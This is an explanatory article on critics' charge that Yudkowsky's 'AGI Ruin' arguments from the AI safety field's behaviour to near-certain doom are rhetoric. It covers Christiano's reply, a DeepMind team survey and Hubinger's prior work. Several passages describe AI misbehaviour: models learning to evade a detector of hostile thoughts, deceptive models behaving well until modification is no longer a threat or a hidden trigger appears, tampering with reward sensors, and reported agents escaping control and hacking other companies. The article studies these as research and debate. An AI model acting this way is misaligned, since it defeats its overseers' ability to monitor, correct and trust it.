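# The charge that inferring AI doom from the safety field's behaviour is rhetoric

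## Arguments that run from the safety field's behaviour to doom

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or humanity intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. A few writers think people will almost certainly fail at it, and that everyone on Earth will die as a result. Most of their case is about how AI training works and what it fails to guarantee, but they also treat the behaviour of AI safety researchers and AI companies as a sign in itself that humanity will not survive. Critics call this part of the case rhetoric. Many of the critics are moderates, meaning people who think AI catastrophe is a serious possibility but reject near-certain doom, and some do alignment research for a living.

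The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and according to MIRI the original aim was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to that problem. By 2020 its leadership doubted that its existing research, or the field's, would produce results in time. From 2023 it shifted much of its effort to warning policymakers and the public. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that he more or less founded the field and considers himself to have failed. Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, is MIRI's president.

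Superhuman AI, or artificial superintelligence, here means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, as in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build it with anything like the field's present understanding or methods. Near-certain doom is the view that extinction or permanent loss of control is overwhelmingly likely if superhuman AI is built that way. In *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5 percent. Soares gives a lower figure for a narrower question, putting extinction within a decade above 50 percent, and says he does not think it inevitable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out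 Humanity*. Because near-certain doom is conditional, someone can believe that building superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone and still hope that governments will stop anyone from building it, which is what Soares campaigns for.

### Two kinds of argument

An object-level argument is about AI systems themselves, such as how training shapes their goals. A field-conduct argument is an estimate of humanity's chances based on how AI safety researchers or AI companies behave. Yudkowsky uses both in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a June 2022 post with 43 numbered points. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can.

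Point 27 in MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin* is an object-level argument, because it doesn't depend on who the AI developers are or how seriously they take their work. Suppose developers have a detector that flags when a model is having thoughts hostile to its makers, and they train the model until the detector stops flagging anything. This training rewards the model for having fewer hostile thoughts, but also for having them in a form the detector misses. So the harder the developers train against the detector, the less trustworthy it becomes.

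Point 42 is an argument from the field's conduct. Yudkowsky says that nobody has a workable plan for getting through the arrival of superhuman AI, and that a humanity on course to survive would have written one decades ago. He concludes that ours is not on course to survive. His evidence is what people have and haven't done, not facts about neural networks, though he does rely on his own technical judgement in rejecting the existing plans as unworkable.

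### What comes before point 37

Yudkowsky makes 36 points about the difficulty of the problem before turning to the field's behaviour in the last seven of his 43, so the field's behaviour is only part of his case.

Yudkowsky would count it as a success if a powerful AGI carried out one hugely important engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries about having to do it without the textbook and on the first attempt. In points 1 to 9 he argues that the problem has to be solved for powerful systems and that there is no second try, since a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would kill the people who could have learned from the mistake. He also argues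 that careful developers cannot simply decline to build AGI, because less careful ones will be able to build it a couple of years later.

Points 10 to 36 are about the technical work. Developers have to train a system in conditions where its errors are survivable, then rely on its good behaviour continuing in conditions where they are not. Some problems may not show up until the system is clever enough to hide them. Nobody can read a large model's internal numbers well enough to tell whether it is plotting, and a person cannot check all the consequences of a plan that only a far more capable mind could have produced.

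Section C follows, with a heading in the voice of an imaginary reader who grants all this but supposes that lots of progress is under way, since there is a whole field called AI safety and major organisations are expressing grave concern. Yudkowsky answers this reader in points 37 to 43. He first brings up the field's conduct to remove a reason for comfort, and it becomes a reason for despair only as the points go on.

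### Points 37 to 43

In point 37, Yudkowsky describes how a bright-eyed young scientist or entrepreneur often takes on a hard problem, ignores the cynical veterans, finds that the thing keeps breaking, and becomes a cynical veteran too. A new field has no veterans yet. His example is the 1956 Dartmouth proposal on artificial intelligence, which said that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in one summer. He observes that people now feel free to stay optimistic as long as they haven't yet failed. With superhuman AI, he argues, the first big failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it, so the field will never have veterans and everyone should adopt a veteran's pessimism now.

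That last step rests on a result in probability theory. A consistent reasoner's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they are to hold it, so they cannot expect their opinion to move in a known direction. Someone who expects experience to make them more pessimistic should therefore be more pessimistic already.

In point 38 Yudkowsky writes that the safety field does not look remotely productive to him. He argues that the real problems are out of reach, so the field has selected for people willing to work in it anyway, and almost all of them choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish and get funded. He concludes that the field is making no real progress and could not recognize real progress if it happened. He adds that a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise, which would drown out what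 little progress was being made elsewhere.

Yudkowsky had made the same complaint the previous September, in a group chat that MIRI later published. Asked how he felt about the safety community and its recent growth, he answered "Very grim." He said that people like projects they know will succeed and yield a paper, and that this preference rules out all real research at the first step. He made an exception for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later wrote a well-known reply to the List, as one of the few people trying to have foundational ideas at all, although he thought the ideas were all wrong. He said Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late". He also credited Stuart Armstrong and Jessica Taylor with particular results. He called the rest a desert of work that was mostly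 fake, pointless or predictable. When an anonymous participant objected that big problems get solved by solving many small ones, Yudkowsky suggested they disagreed because the participant probably expected superhuman AI later than he did and thought alignment less difficult.

Yudkowsky's main example in point 39 is himself. He says he worked out the dangers with "the null string as input", meaning that nobody prompted him, whereas other people came to the problem after someone, usually him, argued them into it. He infers that he should expect little real alignment work from them, since the job consists largely of noticing lethal difficulties that no one has pointed out. He doesn't claim to understand this ability, but guesses that it has to do with "security mindset", the habit in computer security of assuming that a system will fail in ways its designer did not imagine. He says he does not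 know how to train it into anyone else.

In point 40, Yudkowsky explains why he does not expect hiring better people to solve the problem. Recognized geniuses, he argues, usually earned their reputations in fields where results come back fast and everyone can see which ones are good, and they may not do as well without that feedback. They also chose work where their talent would show, which was not necessarily where humanity most needed it, and they probably lack the rare ability in point 39, whatever it is, simply because it is rare. He concludes that paying such people $5 million each will not produce great alignment work, and that neither they nor their funders could tell whether it had. His argument rests on how geniuses become known, and he cites no case of one who joined the field and failed. He does think very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading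 have better odds than a random stranger, and he would have a little more hope in large prizes awarded for good work after it is done.

In point 41 he turns to the List itself. He thinks reading it cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, because such a person would have been able to write it unprompted, and nobody else did. He was still the one writing it twenty-one years after he took up the problem and seven years after others in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers) had noticed it, even though he had tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse. He concludes that humanity has only one person who can do this work, and that surviving worlds, meaning hypothetical versions of humanity that get through the arrival of superhuman AI, do not look like that. He grants that some of his analysis is bound to be mistaken. He also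 allows that someone else might have had all the knowledge and merely been unable to write it up, though he isn't hopeful about that.

In point 42, on the missing plan, Yudkowsky says that a surviving world has a written plan that is not secret. In the actual world, he says, he can instantly point to a gaping hole in every candidate plan he sees. He adds that most organisations have no plan because he has not taken the time to yell at them personally, and that relatively few realise they ought to have even a pretend one for the sake of appearances.

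In point 43 he describes what a surviving world would look like and concludes that ours is not one. In a surviving world, he says, people started earlier, and half of those who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Key people look for flaws in their own plans rather than leaving that to their critics, and pointing out lethal problems does not fall to "one tired guy with health problems". When someone raises a danger that might kill everyone, others respond with a solution or a reason why it won't happen. In our world, he says, they shrug uncomfortably and ask how anyone could be sure. He thinks many of the better worlds die too, because the problem is hard.

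### Before and after the List

The List had a forerunner in Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, two months earlier, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke and quotes its first line, in which Yudkowsky calls it obvious that humanity won't solve alignment "or even try very hard". That last phrase is already a claim about the field's conduct. Although the announcement was a joke, the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky advised people to stop counting on survival but to work at improving the odds anyway. He measured dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore counts for about as much as raising it from one half to two thirds.

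*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, restates the case for a general audience. Much of the book argues directly about AI. The material from points 37 to 43 appears mainly in two late chapters, *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, on how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence, and *I Don’t Want to Be Alarmist*, on how scientists, engineers and policymakers talk about the danger. The tone is less personal, and in place of the claim that one man alone can see the problem, the two writers argue that the field is immature and compare it to alchemy. The complaint about plans is almost unchanged. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they say that a proposal by the AI researcher Yann LeCun has so few specifics that it is hard to criticise, and that this is a common problem with alignment plans.

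### Researchers and companies

"The field" in these arguments can mean safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems safe, or AI companies, which decide what to build, how fast to build it and what to do when something goes wrong. The two are easy to confuse because many safety researchers work for the companies, but either can fail without the other. A reckless company might employ excellent researchers, or a company might listen to every warning and still have nobody who knows how to fix the problem.

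Points 38 to 41 are about researchers and potential researchers, while point 42 is mostly about organisations. In points 37 and 43, Yudkowsky mentions young entrepreneurs alongside young scientists, and "key people" who could belong to either group. The death-with-dignity post includes a short scene involving both a researcher and an organisation. A researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, notices a hint that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, no one knows, and the project continues because competitors are close behind.

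The same mixture appears in the book's supplement on warning signs, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, which compares AI executives to Stockton Rush of OceanGate, whose tourist submersible imploded on a dive to the *Titanic* in June 2023. Rush's company fitted the hull with sensors and cited them in reply to people who said that carbon fibre would fail. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that monitoring would not be enough, and the company fired him. Dismissing such warnings is conduct in the sense that applies to companies. But in July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull, and nobody at OceanGate recognised an emergency, because without a mature theory of such hulls they could not tell which readings were dangerous. This was a failure of knowledge, and it corresponds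 to what Yudkowsky and Soares say about alignment researchers.

Yudkowsky has at times kept the two apart himself. In the 2021 chat, someone asked him whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, and he said technical. Even if projects coordinated vastly better, he argued, nobody would know how to align a system powerful enough to matter before a competitor built an unaligned one. He also thought at least some of the leading people at DeepMind and at Anthropic, another AI developer, would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

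By 2026 these arguments drew mainly on company behaviour. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May of that year and were hacking other companies by July. They add that OpenAI disclosed only part of this at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that the situation had been much worse than the first announcements implied. These are facts about a company's control over its systems and its candour about losing it, and they would be troubling even if the safety researchers discussed in point 38 were doing superb work.

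## What critics mean when they call these arguments rhetoric

Later in June 2022 Paul Christiano, one of the few researchers Yudkowsky had spared in his criticism of the field, published a reply to the List. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. In the last disagreement, Christiano writes that the List is "mostly aimed at rhetoric or pedagogy". This is the best-known version of the charge, and it is milder than it sounds. Christiano is responding to Yudkowsky's claim in point 41 that nobody else could have written the List, and he says that other researchers had little reason to make such a document a priority. He is describing the List's purpose, which doesn't imply that its arguments are wrong. He criticizes Yudkowsky's reasoning more harshly elsewhere in the post.

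Christiano knows the field from working in it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job there as designing and conducting tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. In September 2026 he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

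### Three meanings of the word

"Rhetoric" can simply mean writing that aims to persuade or teach. As a complaint, it can mean that a writer asserts things without arguing for them, or that the writer's conclusion is stronger than the arguments support. A writer has to answer the first complaint by supplying the arguments, but can answer the second by keeping the arguments and stating the conclusion less confidently.

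Yudkowsky calls the List "a poorly organized list of individual rants" in its preamble. He says he had failed several times to write a better one, because readers have different reasons for hope and each wants their own addressed first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AGI Ruin*, introduced it as a list of "Eliezer Rants". Christiano says the List mostly collects older points and rants about them.

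A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the List thought it was a mistake to read the List as a tool for persuasion or outreach, and asked readers to imagine it as the first version of humanity's actual plan for saving the world. On that reading the details matter, and anyone who disagrees should say where. This defence suits the 36 points before Section C better than the seven in it, because an engineer can use a list of ways that training might fail. Section C does include advice about prizes in point 40, but it is hard to see what an engineer could do with its claim that only one person can write such a list.

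Critics who complain of bare assertion have particular claims in mind. Christiano writes that Yudkowsky has a habit of finding considerations that matter in the long run and "flatly asserting that they are relevant in the short term". On interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, he finds mostly general intuitions, which he thinks count for little from someone unfamiliar with current research. In disagreement 12, which bears most directly on the field's conduct, he says that Yudkowsky makes many concrete claims about how research works, including the one about bright-eyed optimism in point 37, without a grounding in the history of science, in how modern academic disciplines function, or in research experience. If he is right, the only support for point 37's familiar story about young scientists is one historical example, the Dartmouth proposal. Christiano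 admits that his own post has a similar weakness. He says he wrote it in the List's "rambling style", and he heads his disagreements "Mostly stated without argument."

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, agreed with many of Christiano's points in a comment under the post. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky would have much more to say about the details of human evolution and of consequentialism, the way a capable system picks actions for their results, if he could justify his confidence. Yudkowsky had told him many times during their debate how hard these ideas were to explain. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky didn't understand them well enough to be so sure, though he allowed that many earlier opponents had been very bad at following the arguments. The inference is shaky, since an experienced doctor may recognise an illness without being able to say how. But a patient who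 can't check the doctor's reasoning would at least want to see a record of past diagnoses, and Ngo's complaint suggests that readers of the List are in the same position. Ngo credited Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but doubted that such abstract intuitions could rule out particular solutions to alignment, which he expected to depend on details. He urged people who share these intuitions to work them out in toy models.

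Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky overstates his case. He writes that Yudkowsky "raises many good considerations backed by pretty clear arguments" but then makes assertions much stronger than those arguments suggest. On interpretability, he says he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made the same claims with moderate confidence. He thinks the overstatement comes about because Yudkowsky sees that a technique doesn't immediately solve a problem and becomes pessimistic about all research on it. To show that a line of research will fail, Christiano argues, Yudkowsky would have to consider all the versions that future researchers might devise, not just find a hole in one. Another commenter, who had privately written a list of disagreements before reading Christiano's, made much the same point, that Yudkowsky slides between saying alignment is hard and saying it is impossible in the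 time available.

Four years later, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a writer who goes by lc, made a related complaint about Yudkowsky's point 12, which says that operating at a high level of intelligence is drastically different from operating at a lower one. The claim is weakly true, lc writes, but Yudkowsky uses it "by sleight of hand" to serve a "broader rhetorical point" that is wrong. In lc's view, developers don't need the methods that aligned GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, because they only have to handle each step from one model to the next. A reader replied that Yudkowsky states such points to make the foundations of his argument explicit, and that handling small steps may stop working once a model is able and motivated to work against its developers. Both accept point 12 but disagree about how much it proves.

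### What Christiano grants

Christiano's description of the field is similar to Yudkowsky's. In agreement 4 he says that many alignment projects "don't make progress on key difficulties", partly because people gravitate to whatever research is most tractable. Yudkowsky gives nearly the same explanation in point 38, but he sees no real progress at all, while Christiano says this of "many" projects and thinks "relatively few" researchers are well focused. In agreement 18 he adds that no current plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration and modification. He describes the prevailing approach as waiting to see whether alignment turns out to be a real problem and improving things from there, and he would prefer a clearer plan further in advance.

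He also thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed that powerful AI was dangerous. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. He adds that researchers in other fields usually choose problems that are just within reach, whereas people took up alignment because it mattered, with no guarantee that anyone can solve it.

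He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what follows from all this. He accepts that there will be a first critical try at aligning a dangerous system, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal before it from experiments and from failures in weaker systems. He worries that nothing forces a company to finish this work, since it can build valuable products without solving alignment. He says this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but does not make the scientific one vastly harder. He also expects AI systems to be useful for alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous, and he thinks alignment could turn out to be easier than feared in several ways.

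Inferring near-certain doom from a weak field also requires assuming that the problem is too hard for such a field to solve, even with help from AI. Christiano thinks "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is". He says it may be very hard, and that people may well fail even if it is easy. He also doubts that worlds where humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for.

By 2026 Christiano was much more worried about the near future. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. Two months later, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the one-year risk looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He lectured in Toronto the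 same month, and *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people.

These figures are far below the 99.5 percent that Yudkowsky gave a reporter, but they cover only a few years and allow for the possibility that nobody builds superhuman AI in that time. The gap is smaller if we assume that developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. In that case, Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and he says most people could then die. His reasons are mostly about AI systems. Companies train agents to maximise reward, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control, and automated AI research could make their successors far more capable within months. He also criticises the industry's conduct, but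 he treats it as something the industry can change, for instance by slowing development and sharing evidence about risks.

### The DeepMind survey

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their views on the List in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022). They answered anonymously and spoke for themselves, not the company. They rated each point on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", and some added comments. The organisers summarised each argument in a sentence or two. Some respondents rated the summaries and others the original text, though all had read the List at some point.

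The text of the post has no counts for points 37 to 43. The organisers put the ratings in a linked spreadsheet, and in the text they name the points that drew the most agreement, disagreement and controversy within the team.

| Point | Claim | Result | A respondent's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | People stay optimistic until they fail | In none of the groups | Humanity seems fairly risk-averse, as its regulators show |
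| 38 | The field is unproductive on the lethal problems | Controversial | Hard to evaluate, because it depends where the field's boundaries lie |
| 39 | Yudkowsky can't train others to notice lethal difficulties | Most disagreement | People can make progress without inventing all the arguments themselves |
| 40 | Hiring geniuses won't solve alignment | In none of the groups | "what have we tried?" |
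| 41 | Core researchers must be able to write the List | Controversial | Reading it can be one of several things that produce real research |
| 42 | There is no plan | Most disagreement | Either there is a plan or many surviving worlds lack one |
| 43 | Too few people have understood the risks | Controversial | Mostly true, especially about understanding |

None of these seven points is among the nine that drew the most agreement, and two are among the four that drew the most disagreement. The respondents may have been defending their profession, which Yudkowsky had just called unproductive, but they were willing to accept other bad news about their work. They largely agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that developers have no reliable way to score whether an output is aligned, and that a system that reasons from goals will not naturally accept correction.

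As the survey's organisers point out, respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but not with its implications for risk, and a single rating couldn't record both opinions. In the summary of point 43, for instance, the claim is only that not enough people have noticed or understood the risks. Christiano could agree with that without expecting near-certain doom. One respondent, however, wrote that anyone with a lower estimate of doom basically had to disagree. Two people with the same view could therefore give opposite ratings if one judged the description and the other judged the conclusion.

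The comments on the technical points show the same split. Several respondents mostly agreed with a point but called it misleading, which is the same complaint about overstatement, though they didn't use the word "rhetoric". In a later note, the organiser expected the overall results to hold, perhaps with somewhat more disagreement, but had not rerun the survey. The organiser had hoped other groups would try it too, but apparently none did.

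### Yudkowsky's defence of his tone

Some readers objected to the List's manner more than its arguments. One commenter thought most of it was good, but called it counterproductive to insult people who might help and to demand that they acknowledge Yudkowsky as smarter than they are. Yudkowsky answered that he had spent years being politer and less personal, and that people had nodded along and gone on with their lives. He didn't expect harshness to work either, but thought it more dignified to fail in a different way. He also said he didn't know how to convey something about how bad the situation was without saying those things. This last point defends the content as well as the tone, since someone who believes that almost nobody in a field can do the necessary work may have no inoffensive way to say so. Another commenter also separated tone from content, arguing that people can give up a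 harsh tone much more easily than they can give up discussing who is good at what.

Several readers said the harshness had worked on them or would work on others. One told Yudkowsky that it had led them to make different life decisions. Another called the death-with-dignity post a turning point in their recent life, and a third blamed the field's lack of influence on its reluctance to be confrontational. In the comments under Christiano's post, Yudkowsky said that the tone of talk about AI safety had changed quickly once he became the first to say that everybody was dead. But a reader in the same exchange, who had expected the List to be alarming, was relieved to find no new kinds of obstacle in it and came away thinking alignment was less difficult than they had thought before.

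These are a few people who chose to comment on forums where AI risk was already familiar, so their reactions don't show how the tone affected scientists or officials who were new to the subject. The fact that an argument changed someone's mind also doesn't show that it was good. One reader without technical training found Christiano's post more convincing than the List, then wondered whether that was just because of how Christiano wrote. The reader advised others without technical training to learn much more before making important life decisions.

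## The argument that nobody else could have written the list

Christiano's remark about rhetoric was a reply to point 41, which together with point 39 makes an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Before June 2022, nobody except Yudkowsky had published a list like this one.
2. Anyone able to do core alignment work would have written one without prompting.
3. So almost nobody except Yudkowsky is able to do core alignment work.
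4. A field in which almost nobody can do the core work will fail.

Yudkowsky's argument, which he doesn't set out in steps, connects writing a list with doing research through a claim about ability. He says in the List that noticing and fixing its mistakes takes "the same ability" as writing it did. If he is right, people who could not have written the List can't correct it either, however well they understand it. He also doesn't know how to teach this ability, so he has no way to end the shortage of people who have it.

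Whether anyone else could have written the list depends largely on whether a comparable list means any text with the same technical ideas, or a single document that gathers them and says bluntly that everyone is going to die. Other people had published many of the ideas by 2022. Blunt documents of that kind were much rarer, but it is far from obvious that a good researcher would have wanted to write one.

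### Earlier versions of the ideas

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has since led the Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic, commented under the List that it was "ridiculously unfair" to say somebody else should have written it. He argued that writing an overview of AI safety involves so many choices about what to include that no two overviews will match. He was also confident that he, Christiano, Ngo or the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the List. He went through all 36 technical points and named an earlier text for nearly every one. He set a few aside as replies to particular bad plans.

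Hubinger then spot-checked himself by picking three points at random. One of his first picks was a reply to a bad plan, so he drew again, and ended up with points 14, 15 and 32.

In point 14, Yudkowsky says that some problems may not appear until conditions are fully dangerous, such as when an AI has a real chance to kill and replace its programmers. Hubinger quoted *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a paper he had co-written, on AI systems that behave well in training only to avoid being modified. According to the paper, such a system might watch for signs that the threat of modification has passed, such as a good opportunity to act against its programmers.

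Point 15 is that an AI's capabilities may grow quickly and break many of the conditions for its alignment at once. On this point Hubinger quoted Ngo, who had written that people will be less able to react if AI develops very fast, and that game-playing systems such as AlphaStar had quickly gone from top amateur to superhuman level.

In point 32, Yudkowsky says it is probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on imitating human words, unless the system contains inner intelligences that work out what humans would say. Hubinger matched this to a passage in his survey of eleven alignment proposals about whether imitation would be enough to make an AI competitive at different kinds of task.

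Another commenter went through the three matches. They found the ideas in the first pair very similar, with the paper giving a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general point. Ngo's passage, they said, is about capabilities growing fast and doesn't connect this with alignment breaking. They had no major objection to either match, but they called Hubinger "quite off the mark" on point 32, because his passage doesn't mention that imitating people well might itself require dangerous thinking. A different reader thought Hubinger had been too quick to dismiss point 4, on why developers can't simply decide not to build AGI.

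The objection about point 32 seems right. In that passage, Hubinger leaves open whether imitation can produce powerful AI and expects it to do well at many intellectual tasks, which is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky says. So of three points chosen at random, others had clearly made one and partly made another, while on the third Hubinger had discussed the subject but reached a different view. Three points are a small sample, but they suggest that others had published a good part of the List before Yudkowsky did, though not all of it.

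One reader wrote that they hadn't learned much from the List. Another had argued against MIRI's plan to build a safe AI as early as 2004, had been more pessimistic than Yudkowsky until recently, and had made a "somewhat similar" list of sources of AI risk. This second reader is nearly a counterexample to point 41. Yet they put the chance of a good outcome at around 20 percent, so a person can notice the dangers early and write them down without concluding that doom is nearly certain.

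### What counts as unprompted

One reply to Hubinger conceded that the List contained little unpublished material. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was mainly complaining that nobody else was discovering new difficulties to add to the List. They thought *Risks from Learned Optimization* was great, but remembered it as "prompted" and not written from scratch, and imagined that Yudkowsky had read it as a publishable version of an idea he already had.

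The same commenter doubted that Yudkowsky had started from scratch, because his claim in point 39 about the null string doesn't fit well with his autobiographical posts. Yudkowsky amended it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He said that the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the science writer Ed Regis, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the futurist Max More could count as people telling him that this was important to look at, though none of them had argued him out of anything. So he had prompts too, though fewer and less direct ones than later researchers had.

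Yudkowsky was also not the first to notice the general danger. Another commenter quoted Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and George Eliot, who in 1879 imagined "steely organisms" superseding us. Neither went on to work on the problem.

Since June 2022 the standard has been almost impossible to meet, because anyone who writes a similar list now has had the List as a prompt. Yudkowsky did invite Hubinger to name foreseeable difficulties the List had left out, and offered bonus points for any that weren't Yudkowsky's own invention. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head.

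One of the five is about adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until it sees an input that it can recognise but its developers can't produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. The model can quickly check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them may take longer than anyone has. Adversarial training therefore can't guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Another is that a model trained to care only about its next step may still deceive people if it cooperates with other versions of itself.

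Yudkowsky urged Hubinger to turn these into a post and to keep going for as long as he could, and also said that he had been trying to list difficulties "more central than those". A reader replied that people probably disagree about which difficulties are central. Christiano makes a similar point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that which ideas the List treats as important mostly reflects what Yudkowsky happens to focus on. This matters for point 41 because if a new difficulty counts only when Yudkowsky finds it central, a researcher who disagrees with him about the problem can look incapable merely for having worked on something else.

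### Ten difficulties in a report by ARC

Christiano's example of earlier work is a report from his nonprofit, ARC, on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows even when they can't check the answer. Christiano says the report describes at least ten difficulties "of the same type and severity" as the roughly 20 technical ones in the List. He thinks that about half of these overlap with Yudkowsky's and that the rest are, if anything, more important because they bear on realistic strategies for alignment.

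One of the ten is that an AI can tamper with the sensors its developers rely on. Suppose developers train an AI to guard a vault and reward it whenever a camera shows the contents in place. The AI can earn its reward by guarding the vault or by holding a picture up to the camera. Any goal that developers define by what sensors report has this weakness. Yudkowsky also covers it in points 18 and 19 of the List, where he says that nobody knows what a webcam would have to show to guarantee that the world outside its view is safe.

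Another is about speed. Developers who want honest answers might penalise an AI for computing for a long time, hoping that it's quicker to report what it knows than to work out what a person would like to hear. But the AI may have learned to search for its own method of answering questions. Finding the quickest method could take longer than finding a slow one, just as a driver in a hurry might take the first route that comes to mind rather than compare every road. So an AI trying to save time overall may settle on a slow method, and the penalty would then no longer favour honesty.

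The List omits this difficulty, which is one of Hubinger's five. As he put it, the fastest way to search for algorithms isn't to search for the fastest algorithm. Yudkowsky may have known about it and thought it minor. But ARC had described it before the List came out, and it is the sort of thing that, according to point 39, other people don't notice.

In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader who had skimmed ARC's report complained that the report had no bullet-point list of difficulties. Someone who had worked on it replied that it is about one central problem, stated at the top, and presents the difficulties as objections to possible solutions. They didn't think a list would have described the difficulties better. Anyone who searched the field's output for documents that looked like Yudkowsky's would have missed this report.

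### Reasons for not publishing

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that people capable of writing the List would have wanted to. Otherwise, even if nobody else had published anything like it, someone might still have been able to. One commenter on the List said he had overlooked people who could have written it but thought they had better things to do, and named Christiano and Soares as examples. Eric Rogstad asked on Twitter why it was so important for someone to write this particular summary at this particular time, since we don't ask of every useful piece of writing why nobody else wrote it first.

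Yudkowsky himself was, by his own account, the one person able to write the list, and he still left it unwritten for years. In point 41 he mentions that he had had other things to do for the last five years or so.

The comments on Christiano's post contain a better documented case. The commenter who had privately listed disagreements with Yudkowsky before reading Christiano's was a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, and the two lists had a lot in common. The student thought other researchers hadn't written a List of Lethalities because such a document wasn't especially helpful and they didn't see it as a priority. Yudkowsky answered "Why privately?!" and asked whether people were worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He said they should talk, especially if they thought they had solutions.

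The student replied with a ranked list of reasons. Turning the notes into a proper post would have taken a lot of effort. Without a name in the field, the student was afraid of seeming like a self-impressed newcomer, and expected someone better established to write a better rebuttal, which is what happened. Next came general anxiety about posting, and then anger, since the student thought the List was somewhere between unhelpful and "anti-helpful" and didn't want to sound too angry in public. The last and very small reason was that the student would soon be teaching a course on decision theory at Harvard and had thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture.

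Another commenter disagreed with the List in several places but hadn't written up those disagreements either. They rested on an unfamiliar way of thinking about how values form, which the commenter wanted to explain first.

These people were keeping quiet about their objections to the List, which is different from keeping quiet about the dangers in it, but Yudkowsky's answer to the student applies to both. He said that in many fields people hold back until someone prominent speaks, and that this was why the tone of talk about AI safety had changed after he spoke out. His explanation works only if other people already had bleak thoughts and weren't voicing them. Yet in point 41 he takes the same people's silence as a sign that they had nothing to say. He could correctly reply that having bleak thoughts is much easier than working out three dozen reasons for them, but he would still need other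 evidence that they hadn't worked out the reasons.

One reader partly blamed Yudkowsky, saying that when a respected leader tells people at length that their attempts are useless, most of them stop proposing ideas, even if they think they have a solution. That may well have happened after the List, but it's a weaker explanation for the years before it, when Yudkowsky was, by his own account, more polite.

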